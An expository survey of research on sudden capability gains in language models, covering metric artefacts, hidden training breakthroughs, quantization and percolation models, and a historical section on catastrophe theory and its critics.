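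Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, over 92 per cent appeared under two scores: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced an emergent ability in small networks that compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly with network size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

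These experiments show that scoring can create a jump and probably created several well-known ones. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

A score that rises smoothly must also measure the right thing. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) give the example of 10 + 11 = 21 in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so counting wrong tokens rates them equally, although the first is off by one and the second by ten. A model can therefore improve steadily on such a score without getting steadily better at addition. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* likewise concludes that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task. The suddenness of these abilities remains contested (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

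### Jumps that survive a finer score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text. They plotted test results against each model's loss on the training text instead of against model size. Models with the same loss performed alike, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more data. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the outset as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exams and two of mathematical word problems, models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

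For the exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with finer scores. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the model reached the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which a model can get on four-option questions by giving each option a probability of one quarter. A model that puts all its confidence in one random option averages 1.5, so it can halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Smooth Brier curves, such as LaMDA's, are therefore weaker evidence of a steadily growing ability than they appear.

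However, scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curves bend rather than jump. Du and colleagues did not apply finer scores to the word problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch there. The 2.2 threshold also depends on their training text and how they tokenized it. They suggest that the four tests improve late because those tests are harder, but they do not derive the threshold from anything else.

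A flat average can also hide movement in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions and sorted them by difficulty. As models grew, their performance on hard questions first worsened and then improved, while their performance on easy questions improved, worsened, and then improved again. The early trends roughly cancelled out, and the average began to rise sharply at about the size where performance on easy questions started improving again. Wu and Lo found opposing trends of this kind on six multiple-choice tests.

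One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses. This plausibly explains why getting better at one thing can lower a score, but Wu and Lo inferred it from the answers and did not look inside the models.

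Wu and Lo also used the explanation to make a forecast. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On the exam benchmark, this predicted the rise, but fitting a single S-shaped curve did not. The forecast was only partly blind, because they located the threshold by eye and chose the form of each curve after seeing the general pattern. They also sorted the questions by the results of the same smaller models, which may have exaggerated the contrast between the groups. Under their finer score, the rise became smooth on a Persian question-answering test but stayed sharp on the exams and on arithmetic, so scoring explains some of these jumps better than others.

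### Sudden learning under a smooth loss

Averages can hide sudden gains during training as well. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, present a method called POLCA for finding them. It divides the loss in two ways: into the losses on individual examples, and into contributions from different directions of movement in parameter space. For a small training step, the change in the loss on one example is approximately the sum, over all directions, of

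(slope of the loss along the direction) × (distance the parameters moved along it)

plus a correction for curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive points in training. For each direction, they then grouped the examples whose losses had changed in similar ways over time.

They tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning three-digit addition. Grouping examples by ordinary loss curves largely separated them by digit position, since the network learned some positions before others. It did not separate out the examples that involved carrying, where a column adds up to ten or more and passes a 1 to the next. In the best of these groups, only 51 per cent of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in the best POLCA group. About a third of POLCA's groups had their sharpest upturn in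 learning after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched points of grammar. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Some groups had smooth ordinary loss curves, but their loss along particular directions changed suddenly.

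The measure of a breakthrough is loose, though, because it finds the moment when improvement accelerates most, and every curve has such a moment, however gentle. The evidence that learning was abrupt therefore comes from the shapes of the curves, not the number of breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues also labelled the groups by inspecting their contents, so they learned that the network had improved at carrying digits but not how it does so. A direction in parameter space may involve every layer at once, so identifying one may not show where in the network the change occurred. The method requires frequent snapshots of training and has been practical only for small models. It shows that sudden gains can occur while the overall loss falls smoothly, but not how much of a large model's learning happens this way.

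### Skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. One quantum might retrieve a fact and another might carry out an algorithm. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and a model learns the most useful ones first.

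Their central assumption is that the k-th most common quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, the loss still to be removed after the network has learned the n most common quanta is proportional to n^−α. If each quantum also uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and this remaining loss falls as a power of size. Many small steps therefore add up to the smooth curve that developers observe.

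The model also predicts that networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum is useful about 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, the hundredth takes about 630 times as long to learn as the first.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed the assumed law. Each input consisted of a subtask label and 100 binary digits, and the network had to output whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. This is a three-coin version of the coin problem that linear networks cannot solve. The network learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate.

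Language models gave less clear results. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in models of up to 6.4 billion parameters. On a few tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens in this larger group depend on several quanta. This interpretation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it can explain an abrupt curve by one quantum and a gradual curve by many.

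The predicted rates of improvement are a stricter test of the quantization model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. A rival model that also divides learning into discrete skills, but relates their frequency to learning time differently, seems to fit published results better. Data on overall loss may therefore support the idea of discrete skills without supporting the quantization model's account of when each one is learned.

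The quantization model assumes that a network acquires each skill abruptly, so it explains why many jumps look smooth when combined, but not why each one is a jump. It could help explain an emergent ability that needs several skills, since a network would fail until it had acquired the last of them. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as a computational module, but they look for quanta by grouping predictions. This can show that a network continues numbered lists, for example, without locating the module that does so.

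### Percolation

Lubana and colleagues try to explain jumps in ability by the structure of the training data. They call an ability emergent only if performance improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve together, and the improvement coincides with the model learning a structure in the data that those tasks share. For instance, a model that learns the syntax of a language should improve at every task that requires grammatical sentences.

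Researchers invented a small language to study sudden capability gains. Its grammar sets the order of the parts of speech, and other rules set which properties can go with which things, so a man can walk but a telephone cannot. They trained transformers on sentences and simple reasoning tasks in this language, rarely showing the same example twice. Performance on several tasks rose suddenly at about the time the models learned the grammar and the rules about properties.

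To predict when this happens, they use percolation, the mathematics of how scattered links join into a large connected cluster. Imagine E things on one side of a page and K properties on the other, with a line for each pairing a learner has met. If each possible line is present with probability q, a thing has about qK properties and a property belongs to about qE things. Going from a thing to its properties and back to other things therefore multiplies the number of things reached by about q²EK. The spread soon stops if this factor is below 1, but can reach much of the page if it is above 1. The change comes at q = 1/√(EK), when there are about √(EK) lines.

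With 1,000 things and 4,000 properties, that is only 2,000 of the 4 million possible lines. Quadrupling the number of properties doubles the number of lines needed. A learner that has seen each pairing separately can thus suddenly gain a connected body of evidence for inferring pairings it has never seen. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicted how the point of emergence shifted when they changed the structure of the data.

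This account explains both the abruptness and the timing of the change using something measurable before training, which is rare among accounts of language models. The change is also a transition in the strict sense, because it becomes sharper as the page grows. But the cluster forms in the data, and the account leaves out which parts of the network represent it or use it to judge a new sentence. The experiments also varied the amount of data in an artificial language. To apply the result to GPT-3's arithmetic, someone would have to specify what the two sides of the page are for arithmetic and explain why a larger model should connect them sooner.

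### Chance differences between runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting parameters can reach very different scores, but all these accounts treat the score at each model size as a single number. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes some apparent jumps to this variation between runs. If runs of the same size usually either succeed or fail, with few results in between, the chance of success can rise gradually with size while individual results jump.

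Suppose five models of increasing size have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of learning a task. Average performance over many training runs rises in a straight line, but a developer who trains one model of each size will, 57 per cent of the time, see only failures up to some size and only successes above it. This apparent threshold is not real, and its location will vary between developers.

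The paper tested whether results divide this way by training small models on addition and then having them add numbers of unfamiliar length. Across random starts, exact-match scores fell into two clusters. To check whether the scoring had caused this, the experimenters also measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously with the model's predictions. The two clusters remained.

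This account predicts that repeated training runs at a single size near the threshold will produce both successes and failures. The cost of training large models makes this hard to test, and most published curves have one run per size. The account also doesn't explain the two clusters. Successful and failed runs may have learned different algorithms, as networks did with the Clock and the Pizza, but establishing that would require examining the networks' internals. Researchers who can train many models can use the clusters to find pairs of networks that differ in little besides the ability.

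### A stricter meaning of "emergence"

Scientists who study complex systems think much of this dispute concerns the wrong property. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a system has emergent properties when a new, simpler description can predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking individual molecules. Under this definition, a system can have emergent properties even if the simpler description doesn't arrive suddenly.

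A sudden gain is not sufficient either. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only once its last piece is in place. Adding that piece makes performance jump, but it does not make a simpler description of the program available. Wu and Lo use double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, to explain the trend on easy questions. Krakauer and colleagues point out that ordinary linear regression shows the same curve, so the curve is not evidence of a new internal organisation.

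Some researchers require stronger evidence of emergence in systems that learn than in simple physical ones. Water molecules are all alike, so any large-scale order must arise from their interactions. Training, by contrast, adjusts each parameter of a language model individually, using text that already contains a great deal of structure, so a new ability may just reflect more stored detail. To show emergence, researchers would have to find the simpler variables inside the network and show that they account for the behaviour.

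By this standard, GPT-3's arithmetic curve is not evidence of emergence, however the answers are scored. The circuit for modular addition is a much better candidate, because five frequencies describe what hundreds of neurons do. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal model of the board. They consider the case unproven because later work described this internal model as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it.

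The standard resembles Ross's demand that an explanation show why the omitted details do not matter, and it is a good test of whether someone has understood what a network gained. It does not help with the timing or steepness of a gain. It would also exclude a large and dangerous new ability that rested on many special cases, although people who worry about such abilities still need a word for them.

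### Whether the metric account removes the puzzle

None of these accounts describes how a large model performs its new task, and they divide the other two questions between them.

| Account | Why abrupt? | Why then? | What was gained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Yes, if a suitable finer score is smooth | Yes, if the smooth trend is known | No |
| Threshold in training loss | No | Only for models trained on the same text | No |
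| Opposing trends on easy and hard questions | Partly, through cancellation | Partly | No |
| Quantization | No, it assumes steps | The order, from frequency | A skill, but not its method |
| Percolation | Yes | Yes, in an artificial language | A structure in the data, but not its use |
| Variation between runs | Yes, for curves with one run per size | Only as a probability | No |

Lu and colleagues, whose work Krakauer and colleagues summarise, attribute many of these abilities to larger models' greater skill at learning from examples in a prompt, together with extra training in following instructions. Researchers partly understand this kind of learning and know that induction heads contribute to it. However, Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score hardly varied with model size, so the known circuit does not explain why larger models make better use of examples.

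All-or-nothing scoring probably explains why GPT-3's addition improved abruptly, but not why the chance of getting each digit right improved at all. Schaeffer and colleagues start from a smooth fall in loss, and as Zhao notes, a scaling law can summarise such a trend without giving a complete causal mechanism.

Even the relationship between digit accuracy and whole-answer accuracy depends on the mechanism. The formula p^L assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Imagine two networks that each get 90 per cent of the digits right in ten-digit answers. One makes errors independently on each digit, so only about 35 per cent of its answers are entirely correct. The other uses a method that gets every digit right in nine sums out of ten and every digit wrong in the rest, so 90 per cent of its answers are correct. Because their digit scores are identical,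 we could distinguish them only by knowing how they add or by examining their errors separately.

Berti and colleagues ask whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a binary score but rises smoothly under a finer one. The binary score is the relevant one for someone who needs correct sums, and a model can become useful to them suddenly even though nothing sudden happened inside it. The finer score is a better place to start when investigating what changed in the network, but it may also be an average that hides abrupt changes. POLCA detected such changes beneath a smooth loss in small models, and in the quantization model the smooth curve consists entirely of steps. If large models learn the same way, the metric account replaces one conspicuous jump with many small ones whose mechanisms nobody has yet described.

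## Catastrophe theory: an earlier geometry of sudden change and its critics

In the 1970s, a group of mathematicians tried to explain sudden changes in systems whose mechanisms nobody had described. The French mathematician René Thom had found a short list of geometric forms that such changes could take, and his English colleague Christopher Zeeman applied the list to stock-market crashes, prison riots, nerve impulses and fighting dogs. The theory was covered in national magazines and soon became something of a fad, according to *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory*. Critics objected that many of the models only described jumps that everyone already knew about.

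### Seven standard forms

The theory grew out of experiments with light, as Thom (2010) recalls in *To Predict is not to Explain*, a book of interviews. At the University of Strasbourg, he borrowed a mirror and a prism from a physicist to study caustics, the bright curves that form when a curved surface reflects or bends light, like those often seen on the surface of a cup of coffee. As Thom moved the instruments, the curves changed shape and formed types he had not expected, which took him two or three years to explain.

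His explanation applies to any system that settles at a low point of some potential, as a ball settles in a valley. The shape of the potential depends on a few controls, such as temperature and pressure. A small change in the controls usually just shifts the valley a little. But a valley can vanish or split in two at a degenerate critical point, where the slope is zero and the curvature is also zero in at least one direction.

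Thom's theorem states that near such a point, a smooth potential with at most four controls almost always has one of seven forms, up to a smooth stretching or bending of its variables. A tiny change in the potential would destroy the exceptions. The system may have billions of variables, but only the directions with zero curvature matter, and there are at most two. Zeeman's 1976 *Scientific American* article, *Catastrophe Theory*, lists the forms.

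| Name | Controls | Standard potential |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | x³/3 − ax |
| Cusp | 2 | x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax |
| Swallowtail | 3 | x⁵/5 − cx³/3 − bx²/2 − ax |
| Butterfly | 4 | x⁶/6 − dx⁴/4 − cx³/3 − bx²/2 − ax |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | x³ + y³ + cxy + by + ax |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | x³ − xy² + c(x² + y²) + by + ax |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | x²y + y⁴ + dy² + cx² + by + ax |

The theorem does not depend on what the system is made of. In *Continuous models*, a passage reproduced from his main book on the theory, Thom proposes assuming that some unknown differential equation underlies a process and deducing from this what kinds of sudden change the process can undergo.

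### A jump worked out in the cusp

Most of Zeeman's models use the cusp, whose potential is

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

The system rests where the slope is zero, so x³ − bx − a = 0. The table shows the resting states for b = 3 as a increases.

| a | Lower valley | Ridge | Upper valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | none | none |
| −2 | −2 | 1 (merged with the upper valley) | 1 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
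| 1.9 | −1.18 | −0.81 | 1.99 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 (merged with the lower valley) | 2 |
| 3 | none | none | 2.10 |

Suppose the system starts in the lower valley at a = 0, and an experimenter slowly raises a. At first x rises gradually, from −1.73 to −1. At a = 2 the valley meets the ridge and vanishes, and the system jumps to x = 2. If the experimenter then lowers a, the system stays in the upper valley until a = −2, where that valley vanishes at x = 1 and the system drops to x = −2. This is the same hysteresis as in the finger model.

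For other positive values of b, the jumps come at a = ±2(b/3)^(3/2) and have size √(3b). With b = 0.75, they come at ±0.25 and are half as large as before. When b is zero or negative, there is only one valley, and x changes smoothly. On a map of a and b, the jumps lie along two curves that meet in a point, which gives the cusp its name. An experimenter can go round this point by lowering b below zero before changing a, and so reach the upper state without a jump.

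The cusp shows that sudden effects need not have sudden causes. Stewart (1997) writes in *Speaking Volumes* that scientists often assume they must. But the numbers above hold only in the standard coordinates. Because the theorem allows any smooth stretching of the variables, it does not determine the temperature or weight at which a real system will jump.

### The angry, frightened dog

Zeeman's main example was aggression in dogs. He took its two controls, rage and fear, from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who had proposed that a dog's rage can be read from how far its mouth opens and its fear from how far its ears lie back. The state x is the dog's behaviour, which Zeeman ranked from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack. In the formula, a corresponds roughly to rage minus fear, and b to their combined strength.

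An enraged dog will probably attack, a frightened one will probably flee, and one that feels neither emotion will probably do little. Zeeman argued that a dog that is both enraged and frightened will either attack or flee, and that neutral behaviour is then the least likely. He inferred the whole folded surface of the cusp from this split into two likely behaviours. The model implies that an attacking dog will keep attacking as its fear rises until it suddenly flees, and that a cowering dog will keep cowering as its rage rises until it suddenly attacks. If both emotions grow together from a neutral start, a slight difference between them decides whether the dog attacks or flees.

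Zeeman gave a way to measure rage and fear, but he reported no measurements of any dog and did not quantify the behaviours. His version for territorial fish gives a more definite prediction. A fish returning home flees from a larger intruder until it is close to its nest, then turns and defends the nest. A fish that starts at the nest chases the intruder out to some distance and then gives up. Hysteresis implies that the chase should end farther from the nest than the point where the returning fish turns to fight, which an observer could check by measuring the two distances.

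Zeeman wrote that each of these models is "a phenomenological model only; it cannot yet be said to explain the behavior". He asked what keeps an animal on the surface and makes it jump at the edge, and compared the dog to a toy he had built from a cardboard disk and two rubber bands. Moving the free end of one band makes the disk turn smoothly in some places and flip in others. The toy's mechanism is known. Friction brings the disk to rest where the bands store the least energy. For the dog, Zeeman suggested that stable states of networks in the brain, probably in the limbic system, play the role of these resting positions. He did not know what those networks were, and inferred the stable states from the moods that the model was supposed to explain. He acknowledged that the brain has rhythmic states, such as alpha waves, and that the seven forms do not cover jumps between them.

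### The charge of restating the jump

Héctor Sussmann, a mathematician at Rutgers University, began publishing criticism of the theory in 1976. In a paper also titled *Catastrophe Theory*, he calls his view of science "Popperian", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation. He and Raphael Zahler attacked the applied models in *Nature* in 1977. Their 1978 paper, *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, concentrates on a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman.

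In the war model, the controls are the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting, and the behaviour ranges from surrender through negotiation to full-scale attack. When threat and cost are both high, public opinion splits into hawks and doves. The government follows opinion because it wants support, which keeps the nation on the model's surface. A threatened nation may therefore make several concessions and then suddenly declare war, while a nation at war may escalate as its costs rise and then suddenly surrender.

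Sussmann and Zahler argue that the catastrophes in such models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". They add that the models use no deep mathematics and rest on ambiguous or far-fetched hypotheses. In their view, Thom's theorem is uninformative for applications, and better and simpler tools exist.

The charge of restatement is convincing for the jump itself. Isnard and Zeeman assumed that opinion splits in two, and a nation that can hold only one of two opposed policies must jump if it changes from one to the other. Drawing the surface doesn't explain the split. Zeeman could answer that the surface also ties the jump to other features. He listed five that belong together: two likely behaviours, sudden changes between them, hysteresis, an intermediate range that the system avoids, and large effects from small initial differences. Finding one of these gives a researcher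 reason to look for the other four, which a bare report of a jump would not.

However, these links depend on how the system moves, as one of Zeeman's own examples shows. The van der Waals equation for liquids and gases can be written as a cusp, with density as the state, yet water ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature. It switches when the other valley becomes the deeper one, before its own valley vanishes, and so shows no hysteresis. It stays in the old state for longer only under special conditions, such as when someone carefully heats very pure water past its boiling point. Two systems with the same potential can therefore jump at different places. To predict hysteresis in a dog or a government, Zeeman had to assume that it behaves like the rubber-band toy rather than like boiling water, and only knowledge of the mechanism, or an experiment, could justify that assumption.

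### Replies and requests for data

Defenders of the theory disputed the critics' accuracy. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, notes that letters to *Nature* had pointed out many errors and misquotations in the 1977 article. He also complains that the critics had overlooked two papers on denaturation, the loss of a protein's shape, that had already answered their legitimate objections. This is a fair defence of the work on proteins, but not of the war model.

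In 1976 Zeeman looked forward to experimental tests of the models over the coming decade, and wrote that no one could judge the method's true worth until then. He reported that recent experiments on embryos appeared to confirm some of his predictions in biology. According to Thom, Zeeman remained optimistic that the theory could produce numerical results.

Seven years later, few such tests existed in the social sciences. *Catastrophe Theory* (Johnson and Lacher, 1983), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, includes a survey by Ian Stewart, who had co-written a textbook on the subject with Poston. Stewart writes that most social science models were still speculative, amounting to the question "What if the world were this way?" He attributes this to history rather than the method, and says that a small but growing number of researchers were testing their models against data. Johnson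 and Lacher recommend funding applied projects only if the researchers name their variables, argue that the model is plausible, and explain which variables they can measure and how. They also advise against funding research on organisations until such projects have shown whether the theory is useful in social science.

Zeeman's dog model, as published, would not have met these conditions. They also show that defenders and critics agreed about what was missing and disagreed mainly about whether anyone was likely to supply it.

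### Thom on prediction and explanation

Thom accepted much of the criticism. He says he had admitted, almost a year before the attacks arrived from the United States, that the theory could not make quantitative predictions. He also says he had told Zeeman that numerical results would be miraculous. He thought the critics wanted quantitative predictions from a theory that was never meant to provide them.

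Thom thought that understanding a situation and acting successfully in it were separate achievements. A man who climbs onto his roof to watch a flood rise may understand his situation perfectly and be unable to do anything about it. Thom's example of success without understanding is aspirin. In his account, which he does not vouch for, healers reasoned that because damp weather makes rheumatism worse, a tree that thrives in wet ground should relieve it. They brewed willow leaves, and the remedy worked although the reasoning was absurd. Thom thought catastrophe theory helped people understand situations too complex to analyse part by part. When critics called it only a metaphor, he took it as a compliment, since there had been nothing before.

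Thom is right that prediction is not enough for explanation, as the barometer shows. But he also needs the stronger claim that a scheme can explain without being open to any test, and his support for it is weak. He holds that an analogy is true if it makes sense when one examines its terms, and cites Aristotle's comparison of evening to old age. That analogy works because a day and a life both visibly end. The analogy between a dog and a cusp holds only if the dog's brain behaves as if it were minimising a potential with two controls, and nobody can establish this by examining the terms alone. According to *René Thom, catastrophe theorist, in the spotlight* (2023), Thom also questioned whether science needs experimental validation, which provoked violent but often justified reactions from biologists.

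In *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, Boutot (1993) defends the theory on similar grounds. He grants that its practical results are limited but argues that it points towards a science more concerned with understanding reality than with acting on it.

Thom made two other concessions that matter more than the one about numbers. He said that once researchers have equations for a process, as they do for the nerve impulse in the squid, they no longer need the catastrophe model. He also gave up a hope behind the theory, that almost all systems governed by differential equations keep the same qualitative behaviour when their equations change slightly. Mathematicians proved that in four or more dimensions, tiny changes to some systems produce endless new kinds of behaviour. The theorem about the seven forms still held, because it concerns only systems with a potential, but it could no longer serve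 as a general model for understanding sudden change.

### Light and beams

Catastrophe theory was more successful in physics. As Stewart explains in Johnson and Lacher's report, physicists deduce catastrophes from an existing mathematical theory, whereas social scientists propose a catastrophe because they have seen something that looks like one.

In optics, the potential is the time light takes to travel along a path. By Fermat's principle, light follows paths for which a slight detour makes almost no difference to this time, so the rays are critical points of a known function. The controls are the coordinates of the place the light reaches, and a caustic forms where critical points merge. Thom showed that a stationary caustic can have only three kinds of singular point. Zeeman reports that the physicist Michael Berry used the umbilic forms to predict new results about caustics and fluid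 flow, and confirmed them by experiment. Maxima and minima count equally here, and no state has to move from one valley to another, so the problem of the dog's unknown dynamics does not arise.

A buckling beam does jump, and a simplified version shows how much a known potential adds. Take two rigid arms of length 1, joined end to end by a springy hinge of stiffness k. Squeeze the outer ends together with a force P, and hang a load F from the hinge. If both arms tilt so that the hinge rises, each at an angle θ, the energy is

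V(θ) = 2kθ² − 2P(1 − cos θ) + F sin θ

The three terms come from bending the spring, squeezing the ends and lifting the load. For small angles and loads this is approximately

V(θ) ≈ (2k − P)θ² + Pθ⁴/12 + Fθ

which is the cusp, with the load in the role of a and the excess of P over 2k in the role of b. Without a load, the beam stays straight until P reaches 2k and then buckles up or down. Suppose it has buckled upward at P = 2.1k. The approximate formula predicts that it will snap downward when the load reaches 0.041k, and the full formula gives 0.043k.

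An engineer can measure k before the beam snaps, and so calculate the load at which it will jump. The engineer also knows why the beam has two resting states and that friction will bring it to rest in one of them. The theorem also shows that small imperfections in the beam will shift the cusp without destroying it. This gives a reason to ignore such details, of the kind Ross found in the reduction of class I neurons. Zeeman relied on the same theorem for the dog, but he had no independent evidence that the theorem's conditions held.

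### Networks and their known potential

Some researchers who study neural networks, including Hoogland and colleagues, draw on catastrophe theory. Work on the toy model of superposition uses a principle from Robert Gilmore's textbook on the subject, that the arrangement of a system's critical points dominates its large-scale behaviour. These researchers start from a stronger position than Zeeman, who had to assume that a potential function governed a dog's behaviour. A network's loss is a known function, so Chen and colleagues could prove that the polygons in the toy model are critical points.

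Thom's list does not apply directly to the toy model. It covers isolated critical points, whereas the model's solutions form continuous families, because rotating a polygon does not change its loss. The jumps also have a different cause. No control changes during an ordinary training run, so no valley vanishes when a network moves from one polygon to the next. The Bayesian learner is a closer match, because the number of examples acts as a control. But it switches when two solutions have equal free energy, not at the edge of a cusp. Water does the same when it boils at its usual temperature.

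Researchers who study large networks have a potential function, the loss, which Zeeman lacked. But they don't have the loss's critical points, and they would have to find them before they could explain a particular jump by the shape of the loss.

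## Predicting and altering a jump before it happens

Zeeman hoped for a decade of experimental tests of catastrophe theory, but few were done. Researchers who study small networks can test their explanations of sudden gains much sooner, because they can predict when a gain will occur and then train a network to check. They can also try to hasten or prevent the gain.

### Signals found afterwards

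In most research on early warning signs, researchers take a finished training run, note when an ability appeared, and search the saved checkpoints for a quantity that changed earlier. They can find one by chance, because many quantities drift during training and some will change before the ability appears. This approach also tends to leave out runs in which the quantity changed but the ability never appeared.

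A forecaster has to choose the signal, the threshold and the range of predicted dates before knowing the outcome, and has to count false alarms as well as successes. For example, one signal in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), computed from networks' internals without labelled data, seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning of grokking. On fresh runs it raised false alarms, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's own interventions.

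Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, including evidence from the local learning coefficient, which researchers have matched after training to known events but have not used to predict one. The survey also describes work by Zucchet and colleagues on how models learn facts. Factual knowledge plateaued while the models formed attention-based circuits for recalling facts, and performance then improved rapidly. Monitoring those circuits could have given a warning, but only to someone who knew which ones to monitor.

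### A ratio that crosses too soon

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that requires neither a known circuit nor labelled data. Yang attaches a simple clustering model to a network's hidden states, in such a way that it does not affect the network's training. The clustering model has several centres and a precision β, which is higher when the clusters are narrower. If all the centres sit at the average hidden state, they stay together as long as β is below a critical value:

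β_c = 1/λ_max

Here λ_max is the variance of the hidden states along the direction in which they vary most. Above β_c the centres move apart along that direction. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one resting state becomes unstable and two new ones branch off. Yang takes the point where β/β_c passes 1 as when the network's internal activity first has usable structure.

However, the bifurcation occurs in the clustering model's loss, not the network's. Yang trained 15 networks on modular addition, and in all of them the ratio passed 1 within about 60 steps. Twelve generalised, after average waits of 1,250 to 38,150 steps depending on the settings. The other three, which had no weight decay, had not generalised by step 50,000, yet they ended with higher ratios than any of the twelve. A high ratio therefore did not distinguish runs that were about to generalise from those that were not.

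To predict when the jump will happen, Yang also needs the strength of weight decay. Over six strengths, the wait was roughly proportional to weight decay raised to the power −1.23, so halving the weight decay multiplied the wait by about 2.3. Liu and colleagues' formula predicts a factor of 2. Yang fitted the exponent to finished runs and describes it as an empirical result, not a prediction of the bifurcation theory. Stopping the runs without weight decay at 50,000 steps cannot show that those networks would never generalise, because networks at the two lowest strengths above zero took about 88,000 and 147,000 steps on average.

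Yang's best-known figures come from training sparse autoencoders, small networks that break another network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Yang trained them on one layer of Pythia-160M, an open language model with public training snapshots. A feature's purity is the share of its 100 most strongly activating tokens that belong to the most common part of speech among them. Yang ranked the features by purity after 5 per cent of training, then compared their purity at the end.

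| Group | Purity at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Top tenth at 5 per cent of training | 0.82 |
| All active features, unranked | 0.58 |
| Bottom tenth at 5 per cent of training | 0.47 |
| 100 tokens drawn at random | 0.22 |

The early ranking is informative, and the fair comparison is with 0.58 rather than 0.22. The correlation between early and final purity was 0.41, up from close to zero before the bifurcation. But the ranking requires part-of-speech labels, and Yang made the comparison from saved snapshots. The language model did not change while the autoencoder trained, so the result is not evidence about when a language model gains an ability.

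Yang also used the ratio to monitor the training of an image network. In two altered runs, the ratio departed from its normal course at the second pass through the data, about eight passes before accuracy did. One run ended up worse than normal and the other better, so an engineer who saw the ratio change would not know whether to stop training. Yang had only one run per condition and chose the alarm thresholds afterwards.

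### A rate law for circuits

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, starts from a known circuit. Dong compares its formation to nucleation, the process that starts a crystal in a cooling liquid, where enough molecules must line up by chance before the crystal can grow. The proposed rate of formation is

J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

N is the number of places where the circuit could form, ν is how often attempts to form it occur during training, and σ(c) is the push from relevant training data at concentration c. K is the number of parts that must be in place at once, β is the penalty for each part (unrelated to Yang's β), and D is the rate at which training destroys the circuit. The exponential comes from multiplying probabilities. If three independent parts each have a one-in-ten chance of being in place, the chance that all three are in place is one in a thousand.

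The equation implies that a circuit with K parts takes about e^(β(K−1)) times as long to form as a single part. The induction circuit has two parts, the previous-token head and the induction head, so the ratio is e^β. Dong measured it as 1.24 on five Pythia models. If the previous-token head reaches half strength at step 1,000, induction should reach it at about step 1,240. Dong then applied this fixed ratio to six other Pythia models. All six predictions fell within 25 per cent of the true time, with a median error of 5 per cent. Baseline predictions from 200 randomly chosen heads were off by 42.5 per cent. On OLMo-1B, an open model with a different design and different training data, the ratio was 1.244.

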